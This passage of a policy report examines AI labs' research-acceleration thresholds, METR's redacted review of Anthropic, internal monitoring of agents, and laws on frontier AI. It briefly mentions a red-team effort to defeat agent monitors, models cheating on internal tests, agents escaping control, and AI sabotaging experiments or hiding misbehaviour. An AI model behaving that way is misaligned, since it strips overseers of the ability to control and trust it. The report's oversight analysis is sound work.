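Anthropic also had to consider what caused the speed-up. It attributed the faster progress of 2025 to factors other than its models, but added, in a passage Zinner quotes, that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" up to July. So by August, its case that it was below the threshold depended mostly on the size of the speed-up.

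Five weeks after that report, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Its system card put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, which doesn't rule out 2x. The finding depended instead on the company's statement that it had seen no "sustained" doubling "due to AI". A laboratory could measure 2x over several months and still truthfully say this if it doubted that the pace would last or that AI was the cause.

In November, METR agreed that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. However, Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July, so the disagreement was narrower than it seems.

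METR published its review 113 days after the August report assessed the models. Judging by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models in the meantime. If progress is twice as fast as before, 113 days bring as much of it as more than seven months used to. An outside review on this schedule can correct what a company has told the public, but by then staff and agents are already using newer models to do research.

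### The November determination

Anthropic reported its change of position in the prospectus for its share sale, which it revised twice in about two weeks. In the original, dated 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. The admission is important because the company was relying on its measurements to decide when to act.

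The 2 November version also stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold, though the company had not yet designated any current model as exceeding it. Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was considering a policy change to keep people in control.

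On 10 November Anthropic removed the sentence about current models and declared the threshold met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which draws on a Gizmodo report, describes the decision as a reassessment that doesn't necessarily reflect a recent technical discovery. That description fits a finding based partly on forecasts. METR had published its assessment five days earlier, but Anthropic did not cite it as the reason.

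Investors learned Anthropic's conclusion before anyone outside the company saw the full argument. On 5 November, Sam McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress at Anthropic, including where the company stood against its policy. In the same statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, he also promised new safety and security measures. When Zinner looked a week later, he found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, the company promised further reports and said it was still assessing the data.

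The order may have more to do with securities law than with safety policy. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to correct the sentence about its threshold before it sold any shares.

The determination had no visible effect on the models already on sale, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before. Release decisions concern one model at a time, but the determination concerned the company's pace and models that did not yet exist, so it gave no grounds for withdrawing a particular product.

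The more useful question is whether the promised precautions were ready. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development, by the time it reached the threshold. In the prospectus, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met that threshold. It also warned that as it used Claude to speed up its own work, it might lose sight of some processes, which might become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. The central logs in its plan are meant to prevent this, but they would have to be running before the work speeds up.

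### A delay, a two-week wait and a proposed law

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November Dario Amodei published a second essay on slowing frontier AI development, which described two steps Anthropic would take on its own and one it wanted Congress to impose on everyone.

Anthropic said it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. It cited the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work. The determination probably didn't cause this delay. Anthropic had already disclosed in the October prospectus that it would postpone pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and techtrenches.dev takes the two announcements to be about the same delay.

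Anthropic's other step is more closely linked to AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

The rule would slow research very little. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every six weeks, roughly the interval between Anthropic's three latest internal models, and each one makes research 5% faster than the one before. Researchers would have to use the older model for 14 of every 42 days, so they would lose about a third of the 5% gain, or less than 2% of their pace. If each model made research 20% faster, they would lose about 6%. The delay would give staff two weeks to look for dangerous behaviour before the model could influence its successor.

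Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days, because AI might soon be capable of building its own successor. If this wait worked like Anthropic's, it would have a much larger effect. With a new model every six weeks and a wait of 60 days, the best model researchers could use for capabilities research would always be one or two generations behind the newest.

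*Same Song, New Ticker* makes two objections to the voluntary steps. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining begins, so they can't confirm the delay. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work, and that boundary is hard to draw even in good faith. For example, an agent looking for security flaws in the training software might find an error that has been wasting a tenth of the machine time. Fixing it would speed up the next model, even though the agent was doing exempt work.

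The author adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's premise that competent operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

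### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published evidence on self-improvement still relies on test scores for individual models. GPT-6 Astra scored below the level that indicates High capability on the debugging test, yet OpenAI announced its automated research intern in the same month. These are compatible because High is defined by comparison with a mid-career engineer, not an intern. But a company that describes its achievements by one standard and sets its threshold by another can claim rapid progress without getting closer to a formal obligation.

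Even a finding of High would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing Astra, because the framework calls for a halt only at Critical. If OpenAI had doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, it would still be far from the fivefold pace that is one sign of Critical. The same acceleration could therefore count as "threshold met" at one company and require nothing at another.

Google DeepMind's framework sets no number for acceleration, so its staff have more freedom than Anthropic's. But its safety reviews also cover large-scale internal use, so a finding could affect a model the company never releases.

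### Has a threshold for AI research held back any model?

No company is known to have delayed or restricted a release because a model had crossed such a threshold. The known restrictions in 2026 had other reasons, including cyber capability, alignment tests and incidents in which agents got out of control.

Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing Mythos. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But Anthropic had concluded in April that Mythos Preview was below its AI research threshold, so that threshold can't have required the delay. The company is also withholding some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers, which are programs that detect and block misuse.

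By mid-2026, Anthropic had already limited its strongest public model's abilities in frontier AI research, while still considering itself below the threshold. The limit may keep outsiders from using Claude to speed up rival laboratories, but it does not slow Anthropic's own staff, who can use stronger, unreleased models.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz doubts that thresholds bind companies. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. Anthropic's behaviour in November fits this only partly. It declared the threshold met instead of rewriting it, although by then the declaration had few consequences under its policy. It also waited two weeks, which went beyond the plan it had published for the threshold. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour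 a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, since a commitment is worth little if the company can reconsider it each time.

### Why release may be the wrong point of control

Withholding a model from release protects the public from its misuse, but doesn't stop it from speeding up AI research, because the developer's staff can still use it. In March 2026, when the public had no access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold uplift from it. The August risk report covered Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A rule that applied only at release would never apply to such a model, however much research it did.

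Companies can also use a model far more intensively than their customers can. Business Today reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimated that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Even a much smaller ratio would let a company do things with a model that nobody outside could try.

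Holding back a release might speed up research. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips to serve customers and 40% for research. If it delays a new model and gives researchers the chips that would have served that model's customers, 10% of the total, research has 25% more compute. In the simple formula, that makes progress 11% faster with a labour weight of 0.55 and 17% faster with a weight of 0.3. The gain might not last, because the laboratory would lose revenue and might later have to buy fewer chips.

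Restricting one model internally may not slow a laboratory much either. OpenAI restricted work on its strongest model in August 2026, yet its researchers ran more experiments per person that month than in any month since January 2025. They presumably moved staff time and compute to other models. Work on the restricted model may well have suffered, but slowing the company's research as a whole would require limiting more than one model.

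Safeguards designed for customers may also be missing for other users. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with Claude. The company disclosed the gap in the August report, and ai.rud.is notes that it had gone eleven months without noticing. Although the lapse had nothing to do with AI research, it shows that a company can protect a model carefully at release and still overlook another group of users.

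Anthropic has some controls on internal use. Its August report describes a review before internal deployment (in the chapter on misaligned models) and several kinds of monitoring. One system checks each action by agents on the main internal platform before it happens, and another reviews their records afterwards. In August the first system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. The second sent people about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures show how much the monitors caught but not how much they missed, and a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was too lenient.

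Release still matters for other reasons. Customers find faults that the developer missed, and their experience gives outside reviewers more evidence. A released model also helps other developers do research, unless its maker limits that ability. A government that regulated only internal use would miss this effect on the industry's overall pace.

Some critics think limits on internal use could do more harm than good. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, supports laws to keep people in control of AI development. But the author worries that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to rules against any use of AI to improve AI, a long-standing practice in the field, and that such rules would ignore the harm to growth and national security. Limits on internal use would also restrict safety research unless they exempted it. Anthropic's two-week rule does exempt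 it, but safety work used only about 6% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July. Most of its research would therefore continue with older models for those two weeks, unless the company shifted more compute to testing the new one.

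## What is disclosed, and who can check it

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether the company keeps to its two-week wait, because the models and research the wait covers are inside the company. Most evidence about acceleration is also hard to check, because the public learns of it from documents companies write or from reviewers they let in.

| Document | Who decides what it includes | Who examined the evidence |
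|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | The developer, and sometimes an outside tester such as METR |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR for some sections |
| OpenAI's reports on research acceleration | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic could remove non-public information | METR, with help from Anthropic's staff |
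| Anthropic's share prospectus | Anthropic, under securities law | Anthropic and its advisers |

A report with no redactions can still leave out much of its evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any redactions. But the report relied heavily on material the public couldn't see, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

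### METR's access to Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR did much more at Anthropic than review a finished report. Anthropic gave it most of the internal data it asked for and about 15 interviews, though the company could refuse individual requests and sometimes did. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it could not rerun a benchmark to confirm a score. If a model had cheated on an internal test and Anthropic had missed it, METR would probably have missed it too. By contrast, in the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. That exercise was about whether agents might act against their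 developers, not about the pace of research.

METR also learned when each model at Anthropic became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Readers know the unreleased models only as Model 2, Model 3, Model 4 and Unreleased 2022. According to The Indian Express, these names were chosen for METR, which understood that Anthropic's staff used others.

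METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

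METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data METR had seen, leaving a summary. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. To weigh these two accounts, a reader would want to know how fast the research staff had grown and who was behind which advances. METR had data on both, but those data are not public.

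Anthropic did not use its right to remove all criticism. KSL quotes METR's finding that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". However, the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

### Are the redactions justified?

In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

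The argument for withholding information is strongest for methods that competitors could copy. If one new training method explained much of the speed-up, naming it could help every competitor. The argument is weaker for results, such as an unreleased model's benchmark score, which show Anthropic's progress but not the methods behind it. Results can still help competitors a little, because they show which kinds of progress are possible and how far a competitor is behind Anthropic.

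OpenAI made a different choice in November, when it published the log-perplexity of its base models, including one it had not released. Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, suspects that METR's unredacted report contains the equivalent scores for Anthropic, though he has no inside information. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that such figures can't be very sensitive if OpenAI was willing to publish them. That doesn't quite follow, since OpenAI may have published them despite knowing they would help competitors, and the same figure could be more useful to competitors if it came from a company further ahead.

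Outsiders also can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's business. Many probably do both. Anthropic therefore asks readers to trust its judgement about what is dangerous to publish and METR's judgement about what the evidence means.

METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", because readers could not assess the evidence themselves or reconcile it with other sources. METR's team did not fully agree about the evidence, so readers who rely on its judgement are relying on the majority view of a small group.

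A second team could reduce this dependence without full publication by reading the same 100 pages and reaching its own conclusion. If it also estimated an acceleration of about 2x, readers would have more reason to believe the figure, even without seeing the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then read the full report without passing a new law, and would not necessarily have to publish it.

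Each additional reader is another possible source of leaks. METR's *Updates* reports two notable security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. But an organisation that holds the research secrets of several laboratories is an attractive target, and it may not be able to afford the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

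Securities law gives Anthropic another reason to stay silent. Mowshowitz points out that the company is in a quiet period after its share sale, until 14 December. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a prospectus leaves out something important. If Anthropic published a striking new figure soon after the sale, investors could ask why it wasn't in the prospectus. This might help explain why McCandlish's promised report on the company's pace had not appeared by mid-November, although Anthropic has not given that reason.

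### Reviewers' independence

Donors fund METR's work. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. It used free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny.

Companies pay the auditors who check their accounts, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid offending them. But the law requires large companies to have their accounts audited, so a company can't refuse an audit because it dislikes the auditors' questions. METR, by contrast, doesn't need Anthropic's money but does need its permission, which Anthropic can refuse next time.

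METR's *Featured Research* shows how much METR's work depends on developers' permission. The page labels each assessment as a partnership or as having had no company involvement. All the listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are partnerships. The only ones without company involvement cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Even when a model can be downloaded, outsiders can test what it can do but not how much it speeds up its developer's research.

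In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could notice a change in the pace of research as it happened, instead of months later. McCandlish stressed in November that METR's assessment was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it. He said METR's work illustrated well why evaluators were a good idea, but did not name any embedded evaluators or say when they would start.

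The closest precedents are short visits to test security. A METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but neither measured acceleration. They show that a company can let outsiders work on sensitive internal systems and publish that they found faults.

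Working inside a company doesn't make an evaluator independent. If Anthropic chose the evaluators, set their questions and could redact their reports, the public would be in much the same position as it is with METR's November assessment. The evaluators would need at least the right METR has to disclose that something is missing. They would be more useful if they could also warn a regulator without Anthropic's consent.

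### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

The law does cover internal use. The framework has to explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months, but these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others, so a model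 like Anthropic's Model 2 needs no public report.

SB 53 does not treat faster AI research as a catastrophic risk in itself. Its definition requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with making weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A company could double its pace of research without having to report it, unless it judged that this made such an incident more likely. If it wrote an acceleration threshold into the framework the law requires, it would have to follow it, but it could put the threshold in a separate voluntary policy instead.

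Companies may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This resembles METR's terms at Anthropic, except that under SB 53 the company describes its own redactions. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. It protects certain employees who report dangers, which matters because an employee may be the only person who knows that a published figure is misleading.

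New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it covers internal use in much the same way and, like that law, has no separate duty to report acceleration. It is stricter in other respects. For example, companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing acceleration. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, lists models that train other models among the possible sources of risk. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, signatories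 should consider a model's ability to automate AI research when identifying risks.

The code still covers what a model can do and the resulting risks, and does not call for an acceleration factor. Companies send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary.

The Act covers internal use less clearly. It excludes research and development on a model before the model goes on the market. Under a recital, a model used for purely internal processes is not on the market if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company might argue that this describes a model used only for research, but a regulator might answer that a model is essential to the next product if it writes most of the code for it. Unless regulators or courts take that broader view, a company can avoid much of the Act by never releasing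 its strongest model.

| Law | Internal use | Acceleration of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered, with confidential summaries to the state | Only through a listed catastrophic risk or the company's own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Covered in much the same way | The same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Unclear for models that a company never puts on the market | Ability to automate research is a factor to consider; no duty to measure the pace |

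The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump, adds promises but no legal duties. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it is voluntary. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. OpenAI says the accord also includes a promise to establish standards and best practices for safety. An auditor could usefully tell directors that the company's acceleration figures are wrong, but the public might never find out.

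### Compulsory tracking

Compulsory public tracking, which OpenAI wants, would improve on voluntary reports mainly because a company couldn't stop publishing when the figures became awkward. The company would also have less freedom to change its measures, as OpenAI did with its success rates between September and November.

A law would have to specify what to track. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at GovAI, proposes 14 measures, including several neglected elsewhere in this debate. Most proposals for measuring acceleration cover how much work AI does or how fast models improve. This one also covers the "oversight gap", the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

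| Measure | Possible sign of a problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on computing power | A rising share may mean that machines are replacing staff | It also rises if a company buys more chips for other reasons |
| How computing power is divided among research activities | More of it goes to running agents | Companies have to classify each use |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | AI helps decide which large models to train or release | Staff have to agree on which decisions count |
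| Defects in AI-produced work, grouped by level of review | Mistakes get past reviewers more often | Companies need to label the work and check it again later |
| Attempts by AI to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour | Incidents become more frequent or severe | Better detection also raises the count |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | The list grows to include important actions | Permissions differ between teams |

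Chan and colleagues argue that the measures are most useful in combination. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions and its work also contained more defects, a company would have a reason to slow down that neither change would give it alone. They also want companies to use test scores and staff surveys to compare safety work with capabilities work. A regulator that received data on how laboratories divide their computing power could investigate the question that METR had to drop at Anthropic.

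Some of this information would be easy to collect, since companies already know their headcount and spending. Outsiders can estimate headcount, and to some extent computing use, from public sources. Rechecking old work for defects would take much more effort.

To protect trade secrets, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and that governments could publish only industry totals or averages. With so few leading laboratories, however, an average may hide important differences or reveal too much about individual laboratories. Suppose three laboratories report that AI agents use 10%, 20% and 60% of their research computing power. The published average of 30% conceals how much one laboratory differs from the others. Yet the laboratory at 60% can subtract its own figure from the total and work out that its two competitors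 average 15%.

Voluntary reporting is biased as well. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruitment, but to omit weak results or report them selectively. They also note that results comparing human-AI teams with AI alone could be awkward for a company either way. A large advantage for the teams could undermine claims about the company's agents, while the opposite result could alarm the public about jobs or loss of control.

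### Shared limits on development

Pachocki goes beyond disclosure and proposes basing common safety standards on log-perplexity, a base model's prediction error. Altman hopes the companies will agree on common limits. For instance, they might agree not to train a base model below a certain log-perplexity until they have shown they can monitor and control it.

Unlike a cap on computing power, a limit on log-perplexity would also restrict progress that comes from more efficient algorithms. If a company's algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then after two years it can get results that once needed nine times as much computing power. A METR employee who writes under the name Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity, adding that efficiency seems to be a very large part of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra also considers log-perplexity a natural measure for limits and hopes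 that other companies will publish theirs.

Log-perplexity doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's advances in reasoning up to GPT-5.2. A laboratory that reached the limit could move its researchers and chips to post-training and keep improving its models.

The limit would also give companies an incentive to cheat by making their models look worse, whereas on benchmarks they usually want them to look better. A laboratory could raise its log-perplexity by switching to longer tokens, unless the limit applied to the error per byte of text. It would be harder to stop a laboratory from training on less text of the kind in the test, so that the model did badly on the test but well elsewhere.

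Laboratories would also need a common test that none of them controlled. Microsoft's comparison with OpenAI relied on OpenAI's test data. Anthropic and Google are unlikely to send their unreleased models to OpenAI, or to accept a test made from OpenAI's code. An independent body could keep the test text secret and run the test inside each company. It would still need access to records of training runs to confirm that each company had presented its strongest model.

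As an easier first step, Mowshowitz suggests that each laboratory publish the trend for its own models, even if nobody can compare the figures between companies. This would show when a laboratory's pretraining sped up, but not why. He reports that Anthropic prefers tests of what models can do, but criticises the company for not naming a specific alternative. Limits based on such tests would account for the effects of training after pretraining, but laboratories would have to replace the tests as they became saturated and agree each time that the new limit was as strict as the old one.

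Someone would have to interpret any measure that a law or agreement used. Even with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and specialists, METR changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks. An official who receives a short summary every three months will have far less information, and may need the power to request the underlying records, as well as staff to read them.
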